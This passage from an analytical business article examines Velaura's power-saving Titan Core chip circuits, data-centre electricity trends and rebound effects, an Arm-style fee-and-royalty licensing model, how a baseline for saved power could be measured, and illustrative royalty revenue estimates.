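The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Electricity use by data centres still rose by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for global demand, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. More people used AI, and they used it for harder jobs, such as agents and video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. At a tenfold improvement per year, a 19 percent saving equals about five weeks of progress, and the 37.5 percent saving about two and a half months. Titan Core's saving would add to the other improvements, but it is unlikely to change the overall trend.

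Economists call this kind of response a rebound effect. It usually works through prices. For example, the owner of a more efficient car may drive more because each trip costs less. Price should have little effect here because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Freed grid capacity matters much more. Total power use could still end up lower than it would have been without the savings if operators met a fixed amount of demand with fewer new sites and gas plants, but that would require demand to stop growing as fast as they can supply it.

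### An upfront fee and a royalty

Velaura charges an upfront fee and then a royalty linked to a share of the power its customer saves, The Next Web reported, citing Reuters. Neither the fee nor the percentage is public. Khemani confirmed to Reuters that the arrangement resembles the per-chip licensing model of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in most smartphones.

Arm has traditionally licensed its designs to companies such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm and collected a royalty based on the number of units sold (Ajmera, 2026, *Arm jumps as new AI chip to drive billions in annual revenue*). Units are easy to count because the manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped, and Arm doesn't have to know how anyone uses them. Velaura's royalty also depends on how much power each chip would have used without Velaura's help, which is much harder to measure.

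The upfront payments are important because royalties on a chip that enters production in 2029 can't be used to pay salaries in 2027. Sacra's *Velaura captures early chip design revenue* says Velaura also charges for engineering work, so cash can arrive while the customer is still designing the chip. Unlike Velaura, Arm has an established stream of royalties from old designs.

Arm has also partly moved away from the model that Khemani cites. In March 2026 it announced its own data-centre processor, the AGI CPU, which it expects to bring in about $15 billion a year in around five years, or 60 percent of its $25 billion target for the whole company. Arm's expectation that it will earn more from chips than from licences makes Velaura's interest in designing a complete robot processor easier to understand.

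### Measuring power that nobody used

Velaura cannot measure how much power a customer's chip would use without Titan Core, because the customer never manufactures that version. A company that insulates buildings in return for a share of the savings can use the old heating bills as its baseline.

The two companies could agree on a simulated baseline. Engineers would lay out the same RTL once with ordinary cells and once with Velaura's, then simulate both on the same work. But the result depends on how well they design the ordinary version. Suppose the arithmetic circuits of an ordinary chip use 500 watts at 0.75 volts, and Velaura's use 250. If the customer's engineers could have run their own version at 0.70 volts, it would have used 436 watts by the square law. The saving falls from 250 watts to 186, and the royalty falls by about a quarter. Because a less efficient baseline raises the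 royalty, the companies would have to agree on how to design it before signing.

A test chip containing both versions of one arithmetic block would give a more trustworthy comparison, because Velaura and the customer could run the same calculations on each and measure the difference. The customer will probably want a test chip anyway to check for errors, and adding an ordinary block should cost little compared with the rest of the project.

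They would still have to determine how heavily the real chips are used. Titan Core gives its arithmetic blocks a separate power supply, so a meter on that supply could measure how much power the blocks use. If the test chip showed a twofold reduction, each metered kilowatt-hour would represent one saved. A customer that used its chips mainly to generate text for a few users would pay very little. However, a hyperscaler may not want to give a supplier detailed records of how busy its accelerators are.

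The Next Web inferred that Velaura earns its royalty only if the customer's electricity bill falls. That would be a very bad contract for Velaura. In the 250-watt example, the operator replaces 100,000 ordinary chips with 120,000 efficient ones, and its bill stays the same. Velaura would earn nothing from a royalty based on the bill, even though this is the case where Titan Core is worth the most. If the royalty were based on each chip's saving instead, Velaura would be paid for 250 watts on all 120,000 chips.

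The contract therefore probably sets a saving per chip in advance and converts it into a fixed payment for each chip shipped. That fits Khemani's comparison with Arm, and both companies could audit the payments by counting chips. The customer would then bear the risk of using the chips less than expected.

NVIDIA now offers some cloud companies an arrangement in which it earns a share of their revenue from the computing it supports, in addition to its normal hardware revenue. That revenue is easier to measure than saved power because it appears in the cloud company's accounts and doesn't have to be estimated by comparison with a hypothetical chip.

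If Velaura licenses Titan Core to a company that sells its own chips, as Gupta suggested to GamesBeat it might do with NVIDIA, the chip company would pay the royalty, but its customers would get the lower power bills. The chip company would have to recover the royalty by charging more for its chips.

### What the royalties could bring in

If Velaura received 20 percent of the value of the saved electricity, and each chip saved 250 to 500 watts for three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn $131 to $263 per chip over that period. With one million chips deployed, it would earn $131 million to $263 million, or about $100 million at the more realistic saving of 190 watts per chip. The 20 percent share and the one million chips are illustrative.

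Spread evenly, that is $33 million to $88 million a year, plus upfront fees. MARA alone received $175 million of Auradine's products in 2025. But Auradine had to pay to manufacture those machines, while a royalty costs almost nothing to collect, so licensing could be more profitable on lower sales. Investors who valued the company at more than $1 billion presumably expect several million chips, a better royalty or substantial income from robots.

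A million accelerators would be a large order for a first product but a small part of the market. At Axe's 2.1 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 2 gigawatts, less than 2 percent of the new data-centre capacity the IEA expects by 2030. A tenth of that capacity would power nearly 6 million chips, and on the same assumptions Velaura would earn $760 million to $1.5 billion from them over three years.

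The customer also needs to deploy many chips. If the upfront fee and the customer's extra engineering cost $50 million, and the customer keeps 80 percent of a $657 saving per chip, it has to deploy about 95,000 chips before the electricity savings cover that cost. Hyperscalers could easily deploy that many, but most other companies designing an accelerator could not.

The basis of the royalty could matter more than the percentage. In the earlier example, the $1.3 billion left after paying for the extra hardware is more than $10,000 for each of the site's 120,000 chips. A royalty of $131 is about 1 percent of that. If Velaura can persuade customers to value saved watts as scarce capacity, it could charge several times as much and still leave them most of the benefit. Hyperscalers, which can also ask Synopsys or their own engineers for low-voltage circuits, will presumably prefer a royalty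 based on the kilowatt-hours saved.
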